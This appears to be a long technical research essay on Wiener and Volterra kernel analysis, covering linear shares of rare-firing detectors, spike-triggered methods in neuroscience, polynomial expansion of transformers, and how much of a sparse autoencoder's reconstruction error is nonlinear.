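For yes/no detectors, which output 1 or 0, a low linear share follows from rarity alone, so it isn't peculiar to ReLU or to units that respond to only one direction. *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that, among all yes/no functions of Gaussian inputs with a given firing rate, a threshold on a single direction has the largest linear part. At a firing rate of one in 256, that maximum is a linear share of 3.5%. The paper also cites a bound on the combined share of orders 1 to k, which is at most about p · (C log(1/p))ᵏ for firing rate p and some constant C. For any fixed k,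 this bound goes to zero as firing becomes rarer.

A similar limit holds for on/off inputs that are each on half the time. *Fourier level inequalities on the discrete cube via complex hypercontractivity* (2026) bounds the linear variance by 2p² log(1/p), so a detector with firing rate p = 1/256 has a linear share of at most 4.3%. A logical AND of eight such inputs fires at exactly this rate and has a linear share of 3.1%.

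So a small linear share tells us little about how complicated a detector is. We can see this by comparing four yes/no detectors of independent Gaussian inputs, all of which fire on one input in 256:

| The detector fires when | Linear share | Average dot product of two firing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One projection exceeds 2.66 | 3.5% | 8.8 |
| Two projections both exceed 1.53 | 3.0% | 7.7 |
| Eight projections all exceed 0 | 2.0% | 5.1 |
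| One projection is above 2.89 or below −2.89 | 0% | 0 |

A detector that is 98% nonlinear could be testing eight conditions, or it could be a one-direction ReLU unit like the one in the first table. Comparing the linear share with the largest share possible at that firing rate is more informative than the nonlinear share alone. The eight-condition detector reaches 58% of that maximum, and the one-direction unit reaches 100%.

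Chen and colleagues base a test on this comparison. They prove that a detector close to the maximum must be close to a threshold on one direction. The last column of the table shows how to measure the linear part from firing inputs alone, using the fact that the average dot product of two independent firing inputs equals the linear variance divided by p². For a fixed firing rate and accuracy, the number of inputs the test needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

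These limits all depend on the input distribution. Suppose the projection is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, plus 10 on the one token in 256 where a concept appears. A detector with a threshold of 5 then identifies the concept almost without error. It fires as rarely as the detectors in the table, but its linear share is 28%. If the concept adds 40, the share rises to 86%. A rare feature can therefore be mostly linear when the concept shifts the projection by much more than the noise does. The 2% figure applies to a detector that picks out the tail of a single smooth distribution, and one would have to measure the projection's distribution before applying the figure to a real SAE feature.

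### One direction in every kernel

In the full activation space, the projection is a weighted sum of coordinates, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with weights that form a vector w of length 1. Awasthi and colleagues show that the unit's Wiener kernel of order k is then a single number times the products of k entries of w. If w = (0.6, 0.8), the linear term is proportional to 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and the quadratic term is proportional to

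z² − 1 = 0.36x₁² + 0.96x₁x₂ + 0.64x₂² − 1.

The quadratic term contains the product x₁x₂, so the two coordinates interact. This interaction comes from our choice of coordinates, and it disappears if we rotate the axes so that one lies along w. A high-order kernel with many nonzero entries can therefore describe a detector that depends on only one projection.

The linear term also points exactly along w, even when it explains little of the variance. A linear fit with an R² of 0.02 can therefore recover the right direction, although it needs more data. For independent Gaussian inputs in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small's activations, cross-correlation needs about 150,000 samples at θ = 0 and about 3.5 million at θ = 2.66 to reduce the error in the first-order kernel to 10% of the kernel's length.

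This assumes that the output is a thresholded unit. When the data only roughly follow one, correlation can fail. Guo and Vijayaraghavan study algorithms that use only averages of the output times some function of the input, including Lee and Schetzen's cross-correlation and many forms of gradient descent. They prove that no efficient algorithm of this kind can always come within a constant factor of the error of the best-fitting ReLU unit. In the proof, they remove the low-order terms from units with high thresholds. Two such units with nearly perpendicular directions are then almost uncorrelated, so the averages contain hardly any information about which unit produced the data. Their algorithm avoids this problem by first selecting inputs with large outputs and finding the direction in which those inputs are most spread out.

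### A filter followed by a threshold

The short description of the detector is a linear–nonlinear cascade, which is a linear filter followed by a function of one variable. For a single unit that function is max(0, z − θ), so the description needs only the direction and the threshold. It is exact for every input, Gaussian or not, while the Wiener series needs infinitely many terms and changes with the input distribution.

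Engineers and physiologists use cascades for the same reason. Hong and colleagues write that Volterra and Wiener series generally cannot capture the sharp onset of a nerve impulse with few terms, and that models with a linear filter and an explicit threshold have been very successful. The two approaches can also be combined. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (Tarafdar, 2026) combines learned Volterra kernels with ratios of polynomials to estimate atmospheric humidity from microwave measurements. Its model reaches an R² of about 0.99 with 384 parameters.

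To use a cascade, we have to guess the form of the system, and a wrong guess can miss what the detector responds to. For example, the detector that fires when z is above 2.89 or below −2.89 has zero linear part, so a procedure that takes its filter from the linear term finds nothing. Even if we knew the direction, a single threshold would miss half of the firing inputs. We can recover the direction from the second-order kernel without assuming anything about the shape of the nonlinearity.

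The series is also more useful when the outputs of many units are summed, as in an MLP layer. The linear term is then the sum of the units' directions, each weighted by its unit's firing probability and output weight, and many different layers could produce the same total. Awasthi and colleagues recover the individual directions, up to sign, from the higher-order kernels if no two directions are parallel. The first table has a zero at order 4 for θ = 1, so a fourth-order analysis alone would miss a unit with that threshold. They therefore use two consecutive orders, at least one of which is nonzero for every threshold.

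If the units fire often, the first two orders may be enough for prediction. At θ = 0 they account for 96.7% of a single unit's variance. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, found that quadratic functions explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a small ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits, when its inputs came from a Gaussian mixture that imitated the digit images. They could then inspect the quadratic coefficients directly, and the leading pattern for the digit 3 looked like a 3. The same approach would work badly for a layer whose units each fire on one input in 256, unless their inputs were far from Gaussian.

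A cascade with a fixed threshold describes JumpReLU SAE features exactly but only approximates TopK SAE features, because their effective threshold changes from token to token with the strengths of the other features. Describing that threshold takes more than one direction.

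## What did the method find, and miss, in biological neurons?

Neuroscientists measured how much of a neuron's response is linear decades before anyone asked the same about a language model. A nerve cell resembles the thresholded unit of the previous section because it adds up its recent inputs and sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, when the sum is large enough. The first two orders of the Wiener series explained most of the response in the retina, but a linear model explained less than half of it in the auditory cortex.

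### White noise in the catfish retina

In the retina, light receptors drive bipolar cells, which drive ganglion cells, whose spikes travel to the brain. Horizontal cells spread signals sideways and influence the bipolar cells. In *Nonlinear Dynamic Transfer Functions for Certain Retinal Neuronal Systems* (1972), Marmarelis reports catfish experiments done with the physiologist Ken-Ichi Naka. In one, they injected a randomly varying current into the horizontal cells and recorded a ganglion cell's spikes.

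The current was 35 seconds of Gaussian white noise with frequencies up to 25 Hz, about twice the highest frequency the cells could follow. They applied it ten times and combined the spikes from all the runs into a firing rate that varied over time. Marmarelis then estimated the kernels with Lee and Schetzen's cross-correlation method.

The first-order kernel predicts that about 10 milliseconds after a single brief pulse of current, the firing rate will rise and then dip below its starting level. The real cell's response had the same timing and shape but no dip, since a firing rate cannot be negative.

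The second-order kernel describes how two pulses interact. It predicted that two pulses about 10 milliseconds apart would at first produce more firing than the sum of their separate effects, and that pulses about 40 milliseconds apart would produce less. Marmarelis and Naka then injected pairs of pulses and observed both effects.

Marmarelis scaled the mean squared error so that a constant prediction scored 100. The linear model reduced the error to 43, and adding the second-order term reduced it to 20. When the stimulus to the retina was spots, rings or uniform fields of light instead of current, the error was 38 to 49 for the linear model and 17 to 26 for the second-order model.

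The remaining error of 20 could come from higher-order terms or from random variation in the spikes that ten repeats did not average out. The formulas for a unit with a threshold 0.15 standard deviations above the mean give a response that is 68.5% linear, 27.5% quadratic and 4% higher-order. If noise made up 17% of the measured variance, the errors for such a unit would be 43 and 20, the values Marmarelis found. The data are therefore consistent with a very simple cell, but without a measurement of the noise, they are also consistent with a more complicated one.

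Marmarelis also had reason to suspect a threshold because the second-order kernel was roughly proportional to products of first-order kernel values, as it is for a thresholded unit. The receptors and horizontal cells responded almost linearly to light. Marmarelis concluded that the signal stays nearly linear until it reaches the ganglion cell, which discards the negative part.

Later recordings, reported in *White-Noise Analysis of Neuron Circuitry* (Naka and Sakai, 1988), confirmed that horizontal and bipolar cells respond linearly but moved the source of the second-order nonlinearity to type-C amacrine cells, which lie between the bipolar and ganglion cells. A kernel that relates injected current to ganglion spikes describes the whole chain of cells, so it cannot show where in the chain the nonlinearity arises. The first two orders still predicted much of the response. *Generation and Transformation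 of Second-Order Nonlinearity in Catfish Retina* (Naka, Sakai and Ishii, 1988) used them to reconstruct a large part of the responses to flickering light.

### The average stimulus before a spike

Many later studies used only the first-order kernel, under another name. The spike-triggered average is the mean of all the stimuli that came just before a spike:

a = E[f s] / E[f],

where s is the recent stimulus, written as a vector, and f is the number of spikes that follow it. If the stimulus values are independent standard Gaussians, E[f s] is the first-order Wiener kernel. The spike-triggered average is therefore this kernel divided by the mean spike count.

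*A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) uses this average to find the filter of a linear–nonlinear cascade. In this model the expected spike count is N(w · s), where w is the filter and N can be almost any function of one variable.

The average recovers w because each stimulus s can be paired with its mirror image on the other side of the line through w. Both have the same projection onto w, so they produce the same expected number of spikes. If the stimulus distribution is spherically symmetric, they are also equally likely, so their components perpendicular to w cancel in the average. The average therefore points along w, whatever the shape of N.

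One can then measure the function N easily by computing the projection at every moment, grouping moments with similar projections, and taking the mean spike count in each group. For two ganglion cells from a macaque, Chichilnisky found that N was a curve that became steeper as the projection grew. The complete model consists of a filter and a three-parameter curve.

### A cell that squares its input

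The spike-triggered average fails if the cell responds equally to a stimulus and its opposite. For example, suppose a stimulus has two independent standard Gaussian values, s₁ and s₂, and the cell's expected spike count is z², where z = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂. The stimuli (s₁, s₂) and (−s₁, −s₂) produce the same expected number of spikes, so they cancel in the average. Both the spike-triggered average and the first-order kernel are therefore zero, as for the two-sided detector in the previous section.

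The variance does reveal the filter, because most spikes follow stimuli in which z is far from zero. If we weight every stimulus by its expected spike count, the variance along the filter is E[z⁴]/E[z²] = 3. At right angles to the filter it is 1, as in the full set of stimuli. In the original coordinates, the covariance of the stimuli that precede spikes is

| | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1.72 | 0.96 |
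| s₂ | 0.96 | 2.28 |

Subtracting the covariance of all stimuli, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and halving the result gives the second-order Wiener kernel. The kernel has 0.36 and 0.64 on the diagonal and 0.48 off it. These are the coefficients of z² = 0.36s₁² + 0.96s₁s₂ + 0.64s₂², with the 0.96 split evenly between the two off-diagonal entries.

This is spike-triggered covariance analysis. An experimenter who doesn't know the filter looks for the directions in which the variance of stimuli before spikes differs most from the variance of all stimuli. Here that direction is (0.6, 0.8) or (−0.6, −0.8), since the cell responds the same way to both. When the spike-triggered average is not zero, experimenters usually measure the covariance around it. Hong and colleagues show that this covariance is the second-order kernel, suitably scaled, minus the products of the average's entries.

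Complex cells in the visual cortex behave much like this squaring cell. They respond to stripes of a particular orientation, but the exact position of the stripes matters little. The standard explanation is that the cell adds the squared outputs of two filters whose stripe patterns differ by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. As the stripes move, one filter's output follows a cosine and the other's a sine, so the sum of their squares stays constant. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* reports a covariance analysis of such cells in cats. In 17 of the 26 cells analysed, it found two filters with similar orientations and a phase difference of about 90 degrees. In the others, it found only one filter.

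The spike-triggered average can also mislead when it is not zero. *Graphics Processing Unit-Accelerated Code for Computing Second-Order Wiener Kernels and Spike-Triggered Covariance* simulates a neuron whose firing rate is the sum of two filter-and-threshold models. The average mixes the two filters and matches neither, so the paper uses the second-order kernel to recover them.

Covariance analysis can also miss a cell's dependence on the stimulus. Suppose a cell fires whenever the product s₁s₂s₃ of three independent Gaussian inputs is positive. Before a spike, each input's mean and variance are unchanged, and no two inputs are correlated. The average and covariance are therefore the same as if the cell ignored the stimulus, and only a third-order analysis would detect the dependence.

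### Why cascades largely replaced kernels

Few studies estimated third-order kernels, mainly for lack of data. Chichilnisky gives the example of a display with 256 pixels, three colours and 15 relevant time steps, which makes 11,520 stimulus values. A full second-order kernel would have over 66 million distinct entries, and a third-order kernel would have far more. Experimenters can collect only a limited amount of data before the preparation dies. Miller and colleagues write that experimenters often give up higher orders to cover a longer stretch of the cell's memory.

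Stopping at second order is a serious limitation for cells with thresholds, because their Wiener series converge slowly. In *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues compare two ways to simplify the problem. A truncated Wiener series allows any number of stimulus directions but requires the response to be a low-order polynomial, while a cascade leaves the nonlinearity almost unrestricted but allows only a few directions.

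One can use the same covariance matrix as the second-order kernel and predict the response with a quadratic function, or use it to find the few directions in which the variance changes and then measure the firing rate as a function of the projections onto them. Schwartz and colleagues prefer the second approach, the cascade, because, unlike a sum of squares, it can describe cells in which one signal divides another.

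But estimating an arbitrary nonlinearity takes much more data with each added filter. If we divide each projection into ten ranges, we need to measure 10 firing rates for one filter, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. Schwartz and colleagues say that typical recordings are enough for one or two filters, and that more filters require further assumptions. One such assumption is that the cell combines several subunits, each with its own filter and nonlinearity. *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* fits such a model to two visual cortex cells and finds four subunits in one and eight in the other, a complex cell.

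Chichilnisky also objects that high-order kernels are hard to interpret. Miller and colleagues reply that Volterra kernels can be read as responses to small groups of pulses. Fixing the delay between two pulses selects a diagonal slice of the second-order kernel, which shows how the pulses' interaction develops over time. Marmarelis and Naka's experiment with pairs of pulses supports this reading at second order. The reading works less well for Wiener kernels, whose linear term can include part of a cubic effect. Miller and colleagues also concede that practical checks on estimated kernels are often unsatisfying.

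Another objection is that white noise is unlike what animals normally see and hear. A model fitted to noise may predict the response to natural scenes badly. The standard proofs also don't apply to natural stimuli, because the mirror-image argument needs a spherically symmetric distribution and covariance analysis in its original form needs a Gaussian one. *Spike-triggered covariance* (Samengo and Gollisch, 2012) extends the covariance method beyond Gaussian stimuli. *Maximally Informative “Stimulus Energies” in the Analysis of Neural Responses* presents a method that works with natural signals and searches for the quadratic function of the stimulus most informative about the spikes.

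Lazar, Ukani and Zhou (2015), in *Functional identification of complex cells from spike times*, return to second-order Volterra kernels to model complex cells, and look for the lowest-rank kernel that fits the data. A low-rank kernel is built from only a few filters. The model therefore keeps the quadratic form of the series but adds the cascade's assumption that only a few stimulus directions affect the response.

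Wu, Deniz and colleagues (2018), in *The unified maximum a posteriori (MAP) framework for neuronal system identification*, describe each of these methods as a choice of model class, noise distribution, and prior belief about which models are plausible. They consider some such assumptions unavoidable, and think reasonable ones improve the result when data are scarce and noisy.

### How linear is the auditory cortex?

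A low R² for a linear model can mean that the cell is nonlinear, that its responses are noisy, or that the experimenter had too little data to find the best linear model. Sahani and Linden designed an analysis to separate these explanations in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?* They recorded from the primary auditory cortex of anaesthetised mice and rats while playing random chords made of 20-millisecond tones. They played each 60-second sequence 10 or 20 times.

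The linear model predicted the spike rate from the strengths of the tones at each frequency over the previous 300 milliseconds. It was therefore linear in the spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is at each moment, but not in the sound wave.

The repeats allowed them to estimate how much of the response any model could predict. Suppose every response is a fixed signal plus noise that is independent from trial to trial. The variance of a single response over time is then signal plus noise, while the variance of the average of n responses is signal plus noise/n. Solving for the signal gives

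signal variance = (n × variance of the average − average variance) / (n − 1).

For example, if single responses have variance 1 and the average of 20 has variance 0.24, the signal variance is (20 × 0.24 − 1)/19 = 0.2. A perfect model would then reach an R² of only 0.2 on single trials. Sahani and Linden divided the variance their model explained by the signal variance. They kept the 92 of 205 recordings in which the signal variance was more than one standard error above zero.

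Sahani and Linden then bounded the performance of the best possible linear model. A fitted model scores too high on the data used to fit it, because it also fits some of the noise, and too low on held-out data, because its weights contain errors. The best linear model's score lies between these two, but in noisy recordings the two were too far apart to be useful. So they plotted both scores against the noise level of each recording and extended the trends to zero noise.

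At zero noise, the linear model captured between 18% and 40% of the predictable response on average. The method was also tested on simulated neurons that were linear except that negative firing rates were set to zero. Both scores approached 100% for these neurons, so the method did not cause the low figure for real ones.

The gap between 18% and 40% remains after the noise has been removed. Sahani and Linden explain that a linear model fitted to a nonlinear cell adapts to the particular stimuli in the data and does worse on others. We can estimate the size of this effect. For the lower-frequency sounds, the model had 720 weights (48 frequency bands × 15 time steps), fitted to about 3,000 time bins. A least-squares fit absorbs a fraction of whatever it cannot really predict, roughly equal to the ratio of weights to data points, which here is 24%. If the true linear share were 21%, the score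 on the fitting data would be about 0.21 + 0.24 × 0.79 = 40%.

Adding a nonlinear function after the linear filter, as in Chichilnisky's cascade, raised the share of the predictable response that the model explained by only 3.1 percentage points on average, so a threshold at the output does not account for most of what the linear model missed. The result is weaker evidence about cascades in general, because Sahani and Linden used only one filter and took it from the linear fit. The chords were also not Gaussian, so that filter may not have been the best one for a cascade.

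Sahani and Linden caution that the result may be specific to noisy sounds like their random chords. But the linear share was similarly low in each group of recordings, regardless of species or anaesthetic.

### What carries over to a network

The correction for trial noise is unnecessary in a network that gives the same output every time it receives the same input. All of the output variance is predictable in principle, so a perfect model has an R² of 1. Any variance a linear surrogate does not explain comes from nonlinearity or imperfect fitting.

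The scores on fitting data and held-out data still need to be compared, since nonlinearity alone can make them differ. But network data are much easier to collect. With 768 inputs and a million independent tokens, the ratio of weights to data points is below 0.1%, compared with 24% in the auditory experiment. The two scores should then nearly agree, and there is no need to extrapolate across recordings.

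We can also choose any input to a network and read every intermediate value. We can run the equivalent of Marmarelis and Naka's pulse experiment by changing two coordinates separately and then together. Marmarelis had to use the final output to infer where a nonlinearity arose, whereas we can inspect each stage.

The move from kernels to cascades helps less with MLP layers. It gave neuroscientists a short description because a few filters could often stand in for a whole cell. An MLP layer is already a cascade, with a filter for each of its thousands of units. Its weights specify every filter exactly, but we lack a shorter description of what the filters do together.

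A linear share in a network also depends on how we describe the input, just as Sahani and Linden's figure depends on the spectrogram. For example, the share can change if we replace the activation with SAE feature strengths, which are a nonlinear function of the activation.

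## Can a whole transformer be expanded, or only one layer at a time?

The neurons in the previous section respond to input from the last fraction of a second, whereas a transformer can use a word from thousands of words earlier and passes its input through dozens of nonlinear layers. In principle, a polynomial can approximate the whole network to any accuracy, as long as the text has a maximum length and the input vectors are bounded. But the polynomial's order can exceed two billion for a 12-block transformer simplified to contain only sums and products. Researchers therefore usually expand one layer at a time.

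### Boyd and Chua's theorem

Early approximation theorems for Volterra series covered only a finite stretch of time. Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, removed this restriction for systems that apply the same rule at every moment. For inputs that arrive in discrete steps, as tokens do, the theorem also requires that the inputs stay below some fixed size and that the system have fading memory. Then, for any tolerance ε, some finite Volterra series stays within ε of the system's output at every step for every such input. For continuous signals, the theorem also limits how fast the input may change.

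A system has fading memory if two inputs that were close in the recent past give close outputs now, even if they differed long ago. To make this exact, Boyd and Chua use positive weights w(0), w(1), w(2), … that decrease towards zero. For every input u and tolerance ε there must be a δ such that any other input v gives an output within ε whenever

|u(−k) − v(−k)| · w(k) < δ at every delay k.

Large differences at long delays have little effect because w(k) is small there. *Universal Approximation of Input-Output Maps by Temporal Convolutional Nets* (2019) relates this property to approximately finite memory, which means that ignoring all inputs older than some fixed number of steps changes the output only slightly.

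Boyd and Chua's example of a system without fading memory outputs the largest input it has received so far. A single pulse of height 1 moves its output from 0 to 1 permanently. A finite Volterra series outputs its constant term h₀ before the pulse and returns to h₀ afterward. Any h₀ differs from 0 or from 1 by at least ½, so the error is at least ½ at some time.

The theorem guarantees an approximation but not an exact series. An amplifier that is linear up to a threshold and flat beyond it has no exact Volterra series for inputs that cross the threshold, because a Volterra series that is linear for small inputs is linear for all inputs. A polynomial can still approximate the amplifier over a bounded range. Boyd and Chua knew of no general procedure for finding such an approximation from input and output data alone. Their companion paper, *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits* (1985), describes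 circuits with fading memory as a very wide class that still excludes "truly nonlinear behavior".

### Does a transformer's memory fade?

A language model's context holds at most a fixed number of tokens (1,024 for GPT-2 small). Earlier tokens have no effect, so the model has finite memory, and any continuous system with finite memory meets the definition. We can keep w(k) near 1 across the whole context and let it fall only for earlier tokens.

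This satisfies the theorem but is not very informative, because a token's influence need not weaken before the token drops out of the context. A system that copies the token 1,000 places back also has fading memory, and its Volterra series is a single linear term with a delay of 1,000.

Transformers also copy by content, which is harder to describe. If a text introduces "Dr Okafor" and later reaches "Dr" again, the model can find the earlier "Dr" and copy the name that followed it, wherever it was. All delays then matter about equally, and the position of the relevant token depends on the rest of the text, so no single linear term describes the rule.

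If the context could grow without limit, even simple averaging would violate the definition. An attention head that weights all tokens equally outputs the mean of their values so far. Changing each value in the first half of the text by 1 changes that mean by ½, however long ago the first half ended. *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) likewise concludes that a transformer does not in general have a decaying memory. In its experiment, a recurrent network failed to learn to imitate a transformer in 1,000 passes through the training data.

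Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, get guarantees for long inputs another way. They let the output depend on the entire past and assume instead that the input varies smoothly from one token to the next. They found support for this assumption in physical time series and used text embeddings as a contrasting case. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) addresses the reverse problem by expanding a target system in a Volterra series and bounding the error of a one-layer transformer that approximates the term of order n. The bound does not give the number of terms needed to describe an already trained transformer.

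### How order multiplies with depth

In attention, each token's activation x passes through three matrices to give a query q, a key k and a value v. The dot product of token t's query with token j's key is a score for how much t should take from j. Without softmax, the function that normally turns scores into weights, the output at token t is

Σⱼ (qₜ · kⱼ) vⱼ.

The query, key and value are all linear in the activations, so this is a third-order term. Each product contains one coordinate of token t and two of token j, because the key and value come from the same token. If each activation is a single number and every matrix is 1, then with xₜ = 2 and xⱼ = 3, token j contributes 2 · 3 · 3 = 18. Doubling both activations multiplies this by 2³, giving 144.

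A bilinear MLP layer multiplies the activation by two different matrices, multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate, and applies a third matrix, so its order is 2.

Stacking layers multiplies their orders. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (Roy and Karmakar, 2026) uses this to bound what a linear-attention transformer can compute. Attention triples the highest order and the bilinear MLP doubles it, so D blocks have order at most 6ᴰ. For 12 blocks, this limit is 2,176,782,336. Increasing every input by one part in a billion would make a term of that order grow almost ninefold.

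Lower-order terms also remain, because each layer adds its output to its input. Without constant offsets, one block has terms of order 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The bound does not measure the size of the terms, and the highest-order ones may be negligible on real inputs. Roy and Karmakar use the bound to prove that some computations need a minimum depth. For example, one step of the causal-discovery algorithm they study can have order 28 even with two variables, so a single block of this kind cannot compute it exactly.

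The order is much lower if we count tokens instead of coordinates, representing the text by one on/off input for each possible token at each position. Squaring an on/off input doesn't change it, and two tokens cannot occupy the same position, so each useful product takes at most one input per position. GPT-2 small therefore has an exact expansion of order at most 1,024, whatever nonlinear functions it contains. But for full-length texts this expansion has as many coefficients as there are possible texts, so it is no shorter than a table of all the model's outputs.

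Transformers made almost entirely of products can work well. *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* reports experiments on language models with about 500 million parameters, in which a version with bilinear MLPs and polynomial attention needed about 4% more training batches to reach the same loss. Its attention multiplies two scores and a value, so it has order 5 and a block can reach order 10. The models kept some normalisation steps, so they were not strictly polynomial. In the comments on the post, its writer mentions unpublished experiments from 2022 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that tried to split ordinary networks into terms of different order. The number of terms grew exponentially, and the writer expects the same problem in polynomial transformers.

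Depth also lets designers avoid high-order layers. In *Learning with Volterra Neural Networks*, Yun, Krim and Bao (2026) build video and image networks from layers of order 2 or 3 and reach higher orders by stacking them. Adding cubic terms to the smaller of their two video models raised accuracy from 86.5% to 90.0%, but also increased the number of parameters from 7.7 million to 12.2 million.

### What softmax, normalisation and ReLU change

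Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With two tokens whose scores are s and 0, the weight on the first is

1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) = ½ + s/4 − s³/48 + s⁵/480 − …

This series has infinitely many terms and converges only for s between −π and π. At s = 4 the true weight is 0.98, but stopping after the s, s³ or s⁵ term gives 1.5, 0.17 or 2.3, respectively. The score is a product of a query and a key, so the s⁵ term has order 10 in the activations before we multiply by the value.

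The exponential alone is easier to expand, because its series converges everywhere. *Expanding Attention* (2026) truncates this series in both the numerator and the denominator, which gives a ratio of polynomials. With terms up to s², the weight at s = 4 is 0.93, close to the true value. But at s = −4 it is 0.83 instead of 0.02, because the s² term gives very low scores a large weight. Models trained with such an approximation can adapt to it. *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026) describes one, BASED, that combines the quadratic term with ordinary attention over a sliding window of nearby tokens. *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (2025) argues that softmax-free attention is a realistic subject for theory because such models perform nearly as well as the best ones.

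Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a token's activation and divides the result by the standard deviation of its coordinates. Doubling the activation therefore leaves the output unchanged, and only a constant polynomial has this property for all inputs. The function also has no derivative at zero. Implementations add a small number to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which gives the function a power series around zero. GPT-2 adds 0.00001, so this series converges only for standard deviations below about 0.003.

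ReLU has a corner at zero, so it has no power series there. With ReLU, Roy and Karmakar's networks compute a piecewise polynomial. The 6ᴰ bound holds within each region where no unit switches on or off, but the polynomial can change at the boundary. Smooth alternatives such as GELU and Swish have power series at zero, but with infinitely many terms. The series for GELU, which multiplies x by the Gaussian probability Φ(x), converges everywhere. The series for Swish, which multiplies x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converges only for |x| < π, the same limit as for the two-token softmax.

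Least-squares polynomials, such as a truncated Wiener series, still exist for all these functions because they rely on averages instead of derivatives. For Gaussian inputs, Belrose and Rigg derive formulas for a single ReLU or GELU layer, and for the gated layers in many recent transformers, which multiply two functions of the input. Their derivation requires every unit's input to be Gaussian, which is true if the activation is Gaussian. But the layer's output is not Gaussian, so we cannot simply apply the formulas again to the next layer.

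### What a layer-by-layer expansion loses

Expanding a single MLP layer avoids most of these difficulties, since the layer has no memory. But the order of a computation then depends on which inputs we treat as the variables. Suppose one layer computes the product ab and the next multiplies it by c. Each layer has order 2 in its own inputs, but abc has order 3 in the original inputs. If the next layer only passes ab on, it is linear in its own input, even though its output is quadratic in a and b.

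We also can't calculate a network's linear share from the linear shares of its layers. For example, a layer that computes y = x + 0.1x³ is 97% linear when its input is standard Gaussian, but two of these layers in a row are together only 44% linear for the same input.

The two layers have the same formula but receive different inputs. The first layer stretches large values, so the second receives an input with variance 1.75 and heavier tails. On that input, the second layer is 59% linear. Rescaling the input to variance 1 raises this only to 73%, because the tails are still heavier.

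Replacing a layer with a polynomial causes a related problem, because the next layer receives inputs that the original network would not have produced. Roy and Karmakar prove a bound on how errors build up over repeated steps of their algorithm, and the same algebra applies to a chain of layers. If each replacement is off by at most ε on the inputs it receives, and each original layer magnifies differences by at most a factor κ, the error after L layers is at most

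ε(1 + κ + κ² + … + κᴸ⁻¹).

For 12 layers and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.12 if κ = 1, 0.21 if κ = 1.1 and 2.6 if κ = 1.5. These are worst cases, since errors can partly cancel. R² is an average over the original network's activations, while ε is a maximum over the altered ones, so a high R² does not give us ε. Measuring the combined effect requires an experiment that replaces several layers at once.

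### How far are activations from Gaussian?

Even for a single layer, the classical Wiener formulas assume Gaussian inputs. Real activations are correlated, clustered and heavy-tailed, and these departures have different consequences.

Correlation alone does little harm, because a linear transformation can remove it from Gaussian inputs without changing each order's share of the variance. Correlation between inputs only makes terms of the same order correlate with each other. For example, if x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the quadratic terms x₁² − 1 and x₁x₂ − ρ have covariance 2ρ.

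Clusters also mix different orders. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2026) reports that many concepts in language models occupy curved or clustered regions of several dimensions. In one hand-picked example from Qwen 3.5, tokens related to the United States form visible groups by meaning, which a Gaussian distribution does not have.

For example, suppose a tenth of the tokens form a separate cluster along some direction. The distance between the clusters accounts for half the variance along that direction, Gaussian noise accounts for the other half, and the projection x is scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The smaller cluster skews the distribution, so x² has a linear part, as it did for the shifted exponential input earlier. Here x² is 27% linear and 73% quadratic. The classical formulas, which assume that x and x² − 1 are uncorrelated,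 would give 27% linear and 164% quadratic, an impossible total of 191%. Stepwise regression on the actual data avoids this error.

Heavy tails give a few tokens a large influence on R². If one token in a thousand has an activation vector 100 times as long as those of the other tokens, it contributes about 91% of the mean square. A surrogate could then have a high R² by fitting those few tokens, even if it fits ordinary text poorly.

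The Gaussian assumption is still reasonable for some purposes. A projection onto a random direction in a high-dimensional space adds up many small contributions, so it is often nearly Gaussian. But training does not choose the directions of MLP units and features at random, and we would expect projections to cluster along a direction that separates one concept from the rest. Belrose and Rigg defend the assumption on the grounds that, among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian adds the least information, so a polynomial fitted to it depends less on peculiarities of the training data.

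For their digit network, an exact quadratic fit to the Gaussian mixture would have required a covariance matrix with about 95 billion entries. They instead started from the solution for independent standard Gaussian inputs, which is easy to compute, and adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. They recommend the same procedure, with samples from the actual data, for activations that no simple distribution describes.

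## How much of a sparse autoencoder's error is nonlinear, and what does that figure measure?

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with 16,384 features leaves about 30% of the activation's variance unexplained, and a linear function of the activation predicts roughly half of that error. Engels and colleagues introduced this split and asked whether the other half might be structure that SAEs can never learn. The nonlinear part of the error is the nonlinear part of the SAE's output with the sign reversed. It can be large even when the activation is a plain sum of features, so its size alone does not show that such structure exists.

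### How Engels and colleagues split the error

Engels and colleagues used public SAEs from Gemma Scope, for the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, and Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 positions of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted regressions on 150,000 of them and computed R² on the rest.

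Write e = x − SAE(x) for the error and Lin[e] for its best linear prediction from the activation x, including an offset. Then

e = Lin[e] + (e − Lin[e]),

where the first term is the linear error and the second is the nonlinear error. In Wiener's terms, the regression removes the first-order part of the error and leaves the higher orders.

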